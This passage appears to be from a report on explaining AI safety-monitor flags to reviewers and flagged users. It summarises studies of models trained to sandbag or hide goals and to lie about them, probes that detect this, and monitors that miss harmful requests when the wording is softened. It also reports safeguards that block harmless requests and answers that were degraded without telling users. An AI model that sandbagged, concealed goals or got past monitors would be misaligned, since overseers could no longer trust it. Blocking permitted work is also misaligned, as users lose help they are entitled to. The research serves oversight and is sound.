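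In the accompanying experiment, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs, the model's predictions and the heat maps, and said on a scale of 1 to 5 whether they would recommend selling the model. With two of the three heat map methods, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on the background. With the third, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the heat maps for the model that relied on the background highlighted the wrong part of the image, but some still recommended it. Participants rejected the other faulty models more firmly, mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong.

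Participants could judge the predictions because they knew something about dogs, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that people might behave differently in an unfamiliar field. A monitor that catches attacks for the wrong reason is like the background model, because its flags may look correct until the traffic changes.

A second study, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked what happens when nobody knows which fault to look for. The 200 participants rated dog classifiers on the same scale, and about half of them had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible misleading cues and told the other group nothing. Participants saw a heat map, scores for how much the prediction depended on named concepts, the training images that had most influenced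 it, or no explanation at all. These were the median ratings for models that relied on a misleading cue:

| Explanation | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people somewhat more doubtful, but only concept scores led them to reject the faulty models, and only when combined with a warning. But the warning also lowered the median rating of a sound model shown without explanations from 4 to 3.

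The researchers also compared explanations using medical X-rays as well as pictures of dogs. Heat maps could confirm that a model relied on a visible cue, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of the image, if someone knew to check for it. They worked poorly when the cue was a blurred background, even if someone knew to check. Heat maps also tended to highlight the tag when the model did not rely on it.

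That last problem doesn't affect a linear monitor, because a feature with zero weight always contributes zero. People would probably still find it hard to notice a cue they didn't expect. A table of counts might help more than heat maps, because it ranks every named feature whether or not anyone suspects it, but neither study tested one. The table would also omit any cue that has no name.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues, and proposes a way to score how well explanation methods do this. A good score would mean that an explanation contains a trace of the cue, but an engineer could still overlook it.

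In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a newer test on language models, using an AI agent instead of people as the investigator. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and not to admit it. The agent could chat with a model and use one extra tool, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

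With chat alone, the agent made at least one correct guess in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which generated many varied texts for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce relevant evidence without helping the agent, because the agent sometimes barely used the tool, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn it into a hypothesis. Human engineers may do better, but they have to take the same steps.

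### Explanations of safety classifiers

Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, looked for faults in a toxic-comment classifier by reading its explanations. The classifier was right on 94% of 4,000 test comments, only slightly better than the 92% it would have scored by calling every comment harmless. It raised 118 false alarms and missed 120 of the 316 toxic comments.

The explanations, computed with SHAP, often attributed a false alarm to a single swear word or political term. In one example, the classifier flagged a sarcastic comment about Hillary Clinton looking down on the "deplorable masses". The comments the classifier missed tended to be indirect, and their attributions were weak and spread over many words.

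This is a plausible explanation of the errors and a good source of hypotheses. But Dhara and Sheth relied on selected examples, so it isn't clear how many of the 118 false alarms fit the pattern. They also found that a few explicit insults drove many correct flags. Since both false alarms and correct flags can depend on a few words, the engineer would need to count which words drive each.

Even a correct diagnosis may not lead to a repair. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five language models, two of which deliberately did badly on some tests (sandbagging). The other team had to find those two, using linear probes for deception among other methods, and classified only one of the five models correctly. When the rules allowed it to retrain the models, it got two right.

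The probes correctly gave high scores to one of the sandbagging models. They also fired on double negatives and repeated answer options, habits that the first team had trained into other models as distractions. The investigators could see this, but they had no way to subtract the effect and check for remaining signs of deception. They also didn't trust the probes enough to act on the correct result. The analysis after the game suggested that looking more closely at which words set off the probes could have given the investigators more confidence.

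They caught one broken probe without using an explanation. They told the model to do badly on purpose, and discarded the probe when its score didn't rise.

After the game, Taylor and colleagues examined the two sandbagging models with sparse autoencoders. The most active features included some for programming errors, hedging and refusal, which might have aroused suspicion. But in the original Llama model, which wasn't sandbagging, the most active feature on the same tests was for refusing an unethical request, although the model hadn't refused anything. The researchers remained "largely divided" on how much the autoencoders would have helped. They knew which models were sandbagging when they looked, so the blind investigators would probably have found the features harder to interpret.

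### A fault that individual flags don't show

Every flag can have a sensible reason even if the monitor has a serious fault. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested 647 harmful requests, each written in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version with the same intent. The language model Gemma 4 31B answered 340 of the indirect versions at least once in eight attempts, but only 12 of the blunt ones. The softer wording still drew harmful answers. Of the 344 requests that the model refused when blunt but answered in a softer version, two graders agreed that 297 had received at least one harmful answer.

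Karne then tested seven monitors, including four guard models and two probes, each set to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. All seven flagged more requests as the wording became blunter, and all flagged a larger share of the requests the model refused than of those it answered. On the indirect versions, the linear probe flagged 67% of the refused requests and 21% of the answered ones, while Llama Guard 3 flagged 26% and 4%. gpt-oss-safeguard had the smallest gap, at 63% and 55%, but its gap widened on the direct versions, to 78% and 39%.

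A flag on a refused request still has some value, because it can alert the company to a user with bad intentions. But the monitor prevents more harm when it catches a request that the model would otherwise answer. An engineer reading the reasons for true flags would see blunt, plainly harmful requests and no cause for concern. Engineers can find the fault only by recording whether the model would have answered or refused each request and comparing the monitor's catch rates for the two groups.

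The monitors and the model seem to share the weakness of treating explicit wording as a sign of harm. To test this, Karne measured the average difference in a guard model's activations between blunt and indirect versions of requests. Karne then added that difference to the guard's activations for indirect requests that Gemma had answered. The guard's flag rate on these requests rose from 26% to 100%, although the text hadn't changed. Adding a random change of the same size had almost no effect.

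Karne also retrained this guard on different sets of examples. After each attempt, the threshold was again set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts.

| Training examples | Answered indirect requests caught | Harmless indirect requests flagged | Harmless requests with harm words flagged | Persuasive attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 8% |
| Harmful requests as first written | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 12% |
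| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 58% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 36% |
| The same, plus safe requests that resemble harmful ones | 91% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 4% |

Training the guard on harmful requests in all three wordings nearly eliminated the misses, but the guard then treated indirect wording itself as suspicious. Adding harmless requests in the same wordings mostly solved this. The guard still flagged questions such as how to "kill" a computer process, so Karne added safe requests that resembled harmful ones, a common remedy for false alarms. This barely helped with those questions. It also made the guard stop catching almost all attacks phrased as persuasion, probably because the added examples were written in a similar style.

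A better remedy was to add harmless requests containing harm words in all three wordings and penalize changes to the guard's scores on harmless text. This cut the false alarms on harm words to 4.8%, while the guard still caught 88% of the answered indirect requests. It caught 23% of the persuasive attacks, fewer than before the change but many more than the original guard.

According to Karne, a style of writing becomes a shortcut when it appears under only one label. So an engineer who tries to fix the false alarms in the earlier example by adding harmless security sessions to the training data should also add attacks that use the same vocabulary. Otherwise the retrained monitor may treat security terms as a sign of safety, and the attacks it misses won't appear in the next table of flags.

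## Showing explanations to reviewers and measuring the effect

Unlike an engineer who suspects a fault and can retrain the monitor and measure its errors again, a reviewer has one flagged case and perhaps a few minutes to uphold or dismiss the flag. A list of reasons may point the reviewer to the part of the transcript that matters, but it may also make a false flag more convincing. Most experiments on how explanations affect people's decisions come from fraud detection, medicine and lending, and explanations have generally improved those decisions less than their designers hoped.

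### What to measure

Appropriate reliance is a better goal for explanations than increased trust in the monitor, because a reviewer who trusts the monitor more may make worse decisions when many flags are false. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) defines appropriate reliance as accepting correct AI suggestions and rejecting wrong ones.

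Suppose a reviewer handles 100 flags, of which 60 are true and 40 false, first without reasons and then a similar 100 with them:

| | Flag alone | Flag with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| True flags upheld (of 60) | 45 | 54 |
| False flags dismissed (of 40) | 24 | 15 |
| Correct decisions | 69 | 69 |
| All flags upheld | 61 | 79 |

When reviewers see the monitor's reasons, they agree with it far more often but make no more correct decisions. They catch nine more bad cases and wrongly uphold nine more flags. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a missed attack is compared with wrongly blocking a user, so a company should report the first two rows separately. Overall accuracy is even less informative when true flags are rare. If 7% of flags are true, a reviewer who dismisses all of them without reading is right 93% of the time.

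The company should also measure how long reviewers take and how confident they are. A reviewer who takes twice as long gets through half as many flags. Reviewers should be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. If seeing the reasons for a flag raises their confidence equally in both cases, they will be less likely to ask for a second opinion when they need one.

### Fraud analysts with and without reasons

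The experiments most similar to a monitor's review queue used a large online retailer's fraud checks. A model scores every purchase, approves the low-risk ones, rejects the high-risk ones and sends the rest to human analysts.

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, had three professional analysts review 1,300 of these uncertain purchases, half of them fraudulent. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then also the model's score, and finally also the six features that contributed most to the score. They were right 62% of the time with the data alone. Adding the score lowered this to 51%, close to chance, and adding the contributions raised it to between 57% and 60%, depending on the method used to compute them. The analysts took 60 seconds per purchase with the data alone and 43 to 50 seconds with the score or contributions.

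So explanations seemed to offset some of the harm done by showing the score, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant. Analysts were least likely to say that the explanation method LIME helped them decide faster, possibly because the same feature appeared in nearly 90% of its explanations. A monitor that gives "credentials mentioned" as the reason for almost every flag would be equally unhelpful to someone who reads flags all day.

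*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) reports a second study with the same analysts that was closer to their real job. Only 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, as in the real queue, and the analysts could escalate a purchase to a senior colleague. Each condition had 500 purchases. Two conditions used fake explanations, which listed either random features or irrelevant facts such as the seconds in the purchase's timestamp. The researchers also calculated the share of possible revenue that the analysts' mistakes would have cost, counting missed fraud as more expensive than a blocked customer.

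| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Average time | Accuracy | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79 s | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51 s | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| The same, with TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 s | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| The same, with TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 s | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| The same, with LIME | 11.6% | 58 s | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| The same, with random features | 9.0% | 56 s | 82.7% | 38.7% |
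| The same, with irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 62 s | 81.2% | 29.9% |

This time the score helped. It made the analysts faster, mainly because they escalated fewer purchases, and each escalation was counted as ten extra minutes. Adding real explanations slowed them down again without significantly improving any measure of their decisions, and the real explanations did no better than fake ones. But they made the analysts feel better informed. Analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, and 27% to 36% with real explanations as well.

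For a safety monitor, the last column would matter most. The analysts caught about ten percentage points less fraud with real explanations than with the score alone, but each condition contained only about 75 fraudulent purchases, too few to tell whether this drop was real. The drop does not show up in accuracy at all. An analyst who approved every purchase would have caught no fraud and still been right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any of the seven conditions.

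Both studies are limited because they had only three participants, who went through the conditions in a fixed order. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that by the end the analysts had learned to ignore the explanations. In later interviews, the analysts said the explanations had helped them find parts of the data to focus on, but they wanted more context, such as how the highlighted features related to past decisions. A company could supply this from its counts of upheld and overturned flags. In the earlier example, the reviewer would learn that only 8 of 608 flags with "security vocabulary" as the top reason were true.

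### When the weights are in plain sight

The retailer's model was a large collection of decision trees. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a simple linear model is easier to judge, in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two or eight features. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some participants also saw the model's weights.

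People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed it no more closely than other participants did on ordinary apartments, where following it would have improved their estimates. They were also worse at noticing its mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't.

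In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model. This let the researchers calculate the weight of advice, a measure of how far the model moved each person:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

where u₁ is the person's first estimate, u₂ is the final one and m is the model's prediction. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the model, and 1 means the person adopted its prediction. Seeing the weights of the simple model didn't significantly change this measure, and this time people who saw the weights corrected the mistakes as well as the others did. The researchers suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment they added a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

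A linear monitor's reasons could distract reviewers in the same way, even though the arithmetic behind them is exact. The experiments tested laypeople on house prices, but they suggest two easy precautions. Reviewers could record a first opinion before they see the reasons, and the monitor could warn them when a case is unlike those it was trained on.

*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) gives some idea of how people read contributions. In the study, 20 students thought aloud while they guessed an AI system's output from a few attributes and a bar chart of the attributes' contributions. When the bars showed both size and direction, everyone roughly added them up, though they often looked only at the largest bars, and one counted how many pointed each way. When the bars showed size but not direction, some students looked for patterns in the bars and ignored the attributes' values. A monitor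 should therefore show each contribution's sign and the total. But the total only tells reviewers that the monitor rated the case as dangerous, which they already know from the flag, so they still have to go back to the transcript to judge whether the monitor is right.

### A biased model that shows its bias

An explanation should be most useful when it reveals that a model is relying on something irrelevant. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with clinicians in 13 US states who diagnosed written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians received AI predictions with explanations and 231 received predictions alone. Some predictions came from deliberately biased models.

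*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Patient Safety Learning, 2023) reports that clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not make up for this. The explanations did reveal the problem by highlighting irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

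A reviewer could easily make the same mistake with a monitor that adds points for text in Russian. If the explanation lists "text in Russian" next to "outbound network call", the reviewer may read both as evidence, since nothing on the screen shows that the language is irrelevant. Engineers could mark the factors that failed the link-to-danger test.

### Results across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. It measured differences as Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two groups' average performance. People with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

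Who was better at the task mattered much more. When people were better than the AI system, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI system was better, the combination did worse than the AI system alone (g = −0.54). One of the experiments shows both patterns. People scored 81% at identifying birds, the AI system 73%, and the two together 90%. People scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI system again 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to overrule the AI system. If so, a security engineer may make good use of a monitor's reasons for cyber flags, while a general reviewer may not.

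*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same team's update, is more favourable to explanations. It covers 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). People gained more from AI help in experiments where it came with an explanation, but the researchers warn against treating this as cause and effect, since those experiments may also have differed from the others in other ways. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, with only small checks by the researchers.

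The form of the explanation may matter too. Cau and Spano had 288 people decide on eight loan applications each. The conditions were no AI help, a prediction without an explanation, and a prediction with one of four kinds of explanation: similar past cases, feature contributions, a rule, or a counterfactual. Feature contributions didn't make people more accurate than the other kinds of help. Counterfactuals improved accuracy, but people rated them less understandable. A company that asks reviewers which display they prefer could therefore pick the wrong one.

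Counterfactuals helped mainly when the AI system was right, because people then relied on it more and found the task less demanding. This doesn't show that counterfactuals help people reject wrong advice. They may still suit a monitor's reviewers, because a counterfactual about missing approval, for example, gives reviewers one specific thing to check.

### Conditions behind the favourable results

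Some favourable results don't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe a study in which five anaesthesiologists predicted dangerous drops in blood oxygen better with an AI system that explained its predictions. But the study compared the doctors' performance using this system with their performance working alone, so the improvement may have come entirely from the system's predictions.

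A study can separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the prediction by testing reviewers alone, then with the prediction, then with the explanation added. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI prediction and 88.5% when a heat map was added. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

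Other studies test only correct advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better diagnoses with explanations, but the AI system's suggestion was correct in every case. Anything that makes people agree with the system more often, even a bad explanation, will then raise their accuracy. The result would apply to a monitor whose flags are nearly always correct, but few monitors are that accurate.

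Explanations look more promising when they direct people to something they can check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of people checking the work of a web-browsing agent. In the first study, participants had a detailed log of the agent's actions but still missed small errors that mattered. In one case, according to the log, the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, and the participant believed this although the browser showed only two.

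The researchers then tried several kinds of summary. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps and the most with a display organised around what the task required. The final interface listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it (g = −0.65 for time), but their accuracy hardly changed (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85). These are small studies, but it is informative that people often said they accepted wrong answers because the agent's process had looked reasonable.

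A safety reviewer should therefore see each reason next to the record itself, such as the command the agent ran, and not only a description of it, though this won't help if the reviewer doesn't look. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who supervise coding agents and found that they aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some of them treated passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

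### Three quarters accepted, fewer than half correct

Reviewers can also use an AI judge's opinion as a shortcut. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 people looked for failures in a shopping assistant. AI help raised the share of successful attacks from 4.0% to 14.2%, partly by suggesting things to try. But when an AI detector assessed whether the assistant had failed, participants often accepted its assessment with little change.

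In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026) give figures for a similar problem at their company, which generates short video adverts. An AI judge looks for scenes that show the product incorrectly, for example with an extra pocket or garbled text on the label. Reviewers see each finding with its evidence and accept or reject it. They accepted 75% of the judge's findings about products, but only 46% of its flags were correct on a separate set of scenes that people had labelled without seeing its output.

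Agarwaal and colleagues point out that the two samples differ, so reviewers may have accepted fewer false findings than it first appears. The judge flagged 70% of scenes in the main review and 47% in the labelled set, so the main review probably contained more defects and a larger share of its flags were probably correct. The published figures allow a rough estimate. In the labelled set, the judge caught about 26 of 29 defective scenes and wrongly flagged about 30 of the other 91. If it made errors at the same rates in the main review, around 65% of those scenes had defects and more than 80% of its flags were correct. In that case, by accepting 75% of the flags, reviewers accepted too few, if anything.

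However, when two reviewers looked at 60 of the adverts with the findings hidden, they marked the product as wrong in 26% of scenes on average, compared with 58% in the main review. One of them had also seen the same adverts with the findings shown, and marked 57% of scenes that way and 19% with the findings hidden. Either people miss most defects until someone points them out, or the findings make them see defects that aren't there. Agarwaal and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the acceptance was over-trust, because nobody labelled the main sample independently.

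Reviewers still rejected many flags, including 153 of the 187 about mispronounced words, which anyone can check by listening. They accepted 90% of findings about garbled text but only 61% of those about a product's shape, colour or markings. The findings may also have kept people alert. The reviewer who saw the adverts both with and without findings marked fewer and fewer scenes over a session only when the findings were absent. Reviewing with findings took longer, at a median of 4.1 minutes per advert instead of 2.9.

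### Flags with nothing to see

All these reviewers could look at the advert, the log or the patient's record, but flags are hardest to review when the transcript shows nothing wrong.

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, gave harmful requests to language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The task was to predict from the reasoning whether the answer would be harmful. This is hard because a model may write that a request is illegal and that it shouldn't help, and then help anyway. A linear probe trained on 100 examples did better on 60 test cases than GPT-4.1 or seven graduate students in computer science.

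Students who had also received the 100 examples with the correct answers did worse than those who hadn't. In interviews, they seemed to have picked up irrelevant patterns, such as the length of the reasoning. So if a reviewer overrules such a probe because the reasoning looks harmless, the reviewer may well be wrong. The company can also let the model finish its answer without sending it to the user, so that the reviewer can check the answer too.

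Sometimes even reading a model's finished answer doesn't help a reviewer judge a flag. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect when a model says something it believes to be false. They tested the probes on two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. Only one had been trained to have that goal, so only its denials were lies. With the models' reasoning removed, no reader could have told the transcripts apart. The probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

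The usual kind of explanation would add little to such a flag. This probe isn't linear, so its score can't be split exactly into contributions from each feature. Even with a linear probe, a top feature named "deception" would only restate the flag.

Reviewers have to look outside the transcript for evidence they can check. One option is to change the situation and ask the model again, as Hollinsworth and colleagues do to establish what a model believes. If the answer changes when only the pressure is removed, the first answer was probably a lie. Their probes also caught open models lying under pressure about politically sensitive topics, where this check works well. To check for a hidden goal, the reviewer might need the model's training data or a record of what it did later.

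The reviewer can also look at the probe's track record, but if lies are rare, most flags will be wrong despite the low false positive rate. With the error rates above, if one denial in 1,000 were a lie, only about one flag in 33 would be correct. Such a flag is a good reason to run more tests or to hold back an action that can't be undone, but it isn't enough to conclude that the model lied. Reviewers should also be able to answer "cannot tell from the transcript", much as the fraud analysts could escalate. If they can only uphold or dismiss, they may dismiss a true flag because they see nothing wrong, or search until they find something that seems to justify the flag.

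### A trial of a monitor's reasons

Since results vary so much between tasks, a company should test its monitor's reasons on its own reviewers. A simple trial randomly assigns flagged cases to three arms: the flag alone, the flag with its real reasons, and the flag with deliberately wrong reasons. Everything else on the screen stays the same. The company should use cases it has already closed, so that a wrong reason can't harm a user.

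The third arm shows whether the content of the reasons matters. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a similar test, in which researchers shuffled the contributions among the features without telling the doctors. For a monitor, the wrong reasons should name things that occur in the transcript but contributed little to the score. Otherwise reviewers will notice at once that the reasons are wrong, as the fraud analysts apparently did when they rated the fake explanations as poor information.

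| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Real reasons beat both other arms | The content of the reasons helps |
| Real and wrong reasons do equally well, and better than the flag alone | Any list makes reviewers look more carefully |
| Both kinds of reasons lead reviewers to uphold more false flags | A list persuades reviewers whatever it contains |
| All three arms do equally well | Reviewers ignore the reasons or don't need them |

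Before the trial, a separate panel should decide which flags are correct. The panel should have plenty of time and should not see the monitor's score or reasons. As the adverts example shows, without independent labels nobody can tell whether reviewers who agree with the monitor more often are right to do so.

The trial also has to be large. To tell 70% correct decisions from 75%, with a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each arm needs

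n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250

independent decisions. The fraud studies had 200 to 500 per condition, so they could easily have missed an effect of this size.

Decisions by the same person aren't independent, because some reviewers are stricter or more skilled than others. If each reviewer decides 50 cases and the correlation between one reviewer's decisions is 0.05, the required number of decisions grows by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. Each arm then needs about 4,300 decisions from 87 reviewers. A company with fewer reviewers could have each of them work in all three arms on different cases, which removes most of the effect of differences between people. But a reviewer who catches a wrong reason may then distrust the real ones, so the order of the arms should vary from person to person.

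To detect a five-point change in true flags and in false flags separately, the company would need 1,250 of each in every arm. With a precision of 7%, an arm would need about 18,000 flags to include enough true ones. If a second stage of checking raised precision to 59%, about 3,000 flags would include enough of both. Adding true flags from test attacks would reduce the number of flags needed, but it would also change how often reviewers expect a flag to be true. The two fraud studies differed in this respect, among others, and reached opposite conclusions about whether the model's score made analysts more accurate.

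## Notifying the flagged person and hearing the appeal

A reviewer often can't tell from a transcript whether a client approved a security test, because the contract isn't in the transcript. The flagged person may be able to supply the contract, but only if they know about the flag, understand what the company thinks they did and have somewhere to send it.

### From the flag to the correction

A complete appeal process has six steps:

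1. The company tells the person that its monitor flagged them and what it did as a result.
2. It says why.
3. It accepts evidence from outside the transcript, such as a signed approval.
4. Someone who didn't make the first decision, and who has the authority to reverse it, looks at the case again.
5. If the flag was wrong, the company lifts the restriction and corrects its record.
6. It passes the result to the engineers who maintain the monitor.

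Correcting the record matters because flags can add up. According to Anthropic, it warns API customers, whose programs send requests directly to its models, based on thresholds of violations across an account. If a company unblocks a session but leaves the false flag on file, that flag may count towards the next warning. In the earlier example, proof of full authorisation would clear the flag, and the company should both store the corrected value and unblock the session.

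Some people who are wrongly flagged won't appeal, so the overturned flags may not be representative of the monitor's mistakes. If security contractors contest their flags and students don't, a monitor retrained on the overturned flags will improve mainly for contractors. Engineers could find the mistakes that appeals miss by reviewing a random sample of the flags nobody appealed.

### A safeguard that users couldn't see

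Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. When its classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity or biology, the user saw a notice and got an answer from a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Fable 5 itself still answered requests about cutting-edge AI development, but Anthropic deliberately made those answers worse without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this only in the model's 319-page system card, a safety document, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

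At that rate, 300 in every million requests would get a weakened answer. Users couldn't report false alarms because they didn't know their requests had been flagged. They could also draw the wrong conclusion from a weakened answer. For example, an engineer who got poor advice about a training method might decide that the method doesn't work.

Researchers and developers objected within hours, and on 10 June Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, adds that every flagged request would visibly move to Opus 4.8 and that API customers would get a reason for each refusal. Anthropic kept the restriction itself, citing its terms of service and national security.

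Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. Anthropic said an invisible safeguard can target requests more narrowly and produce very few false positives. It also told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

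This trade-off is plausible because a company that expects people to probe a safeguard's limits may block a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones. But users couldn't check the claim of "very few false positives" while the safeguard was hidden. By September 2026, Anthropic counted AI development among the categories with the fewest false positives. This suggests that a visible safeguard can still be fairly precise, though it doesn't show whether false positives became more common after June.

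The safeguards that were visible from the start made some obvious mistakes. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, a news report, describes a session that was flagged when the user had typed only "hello" and the model had read no files. Another user couldn't get help editing the CV of an application security architect. Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that simple questions about cancer, including how misinformation about it spreads, also triggered the switch. According to the notice, the safeguards flagged most messages about cybersecurity or biology and might flag safe content too.

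Anthropic deliberately accepted many of these false alarms. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic. Someone asking about cancer can guess the reason for the block from the word "biology" in the notice, but the person who typed "hello" would learn nothing from a category and would need to know which text triggered the flag.

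### What a flagged user can learn and do now

When Fable 5 or its successor, Fable 5.1, blocks people's messages, they see a notice, and most get an answer from an Opus model instead. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, they can also edit the message and try again, or send feedback if the block seems wrong. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including search results, files and its memory of earlier conversations, so text the user didn't write can trigger a block.

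When a request is refused, API customers get a category and a short explanation, for example that the request could enable cyber harm. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories: cyber harm, biological harm, development of competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and general harms. If a refusal fits none of them, customers get neither a category nor an explanation. Anthropic warns that legitimate work can trigger four of the five categories.

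Anthropic charges for some refusals even when the model has written nothing, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It does this in biology, AI development and reasoning extraction, the three categories where it finds few false positives, but anyone it wrongly flags there is charged too.

Editing and retrying is quick, but it doesn't correct a false flag. If the new wording gets through, the user may not know why the old wording was flagged, and the company may never learn that its monitor made a mistake.

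In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 89 programming tasks under different security restrictions and recorded the refusals that the coding agents received. Safety refusals appeared in 98 of 9,612 runs.

| Model | Runs affected | Runs ended | Reason given in the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43 | 18 | Possible cybersecurity risk |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38 | 38 | Cybersecurity topic |
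| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 9 | Apparent breach of the usage policy |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7 | 7 | Flag from the model's own safeguards |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 1 | Limits on harmful cyber content |

None of these messages identifies the command or text that caused the flag. The first two mention programmes that give verified security professionals wider access. Joining one is a form of recourse because it may prevent the next flag, but nobody reviews the original flag.

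OpenAI's agent software automatically retried after a refusal, and 25 of the 43 affected runs finished. Some tasks were refused on one attempt and allowed on another. If a retry succeeds, the first flag may have been a mistake, or the case may have been close to the threshold.

Even a visible notice may not reach the person responsible for an agent. Opus 4.8 answered 29.9% of the requests that Davidovich and colleagues sent to Fable 5, and nothing looked unusual to the agent. But the API response records the switch of models, so the agent's owner can discover it by keeping and checking a log.

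*Cyber Verification Program* describes the evidence Anthropic accepts from security professionals. Individuals and organisations can apply for permission to do defensive work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Only organisations can apply for permission to simulate attacks, and those decisions should take two weeks but currently take longer. In-house teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, so a screenshot usually isn't enough. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic may still flag some legitimate work by approved applicants.

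The programme establishes who someone is and what work they do, but not whether a client approved the flagged action.

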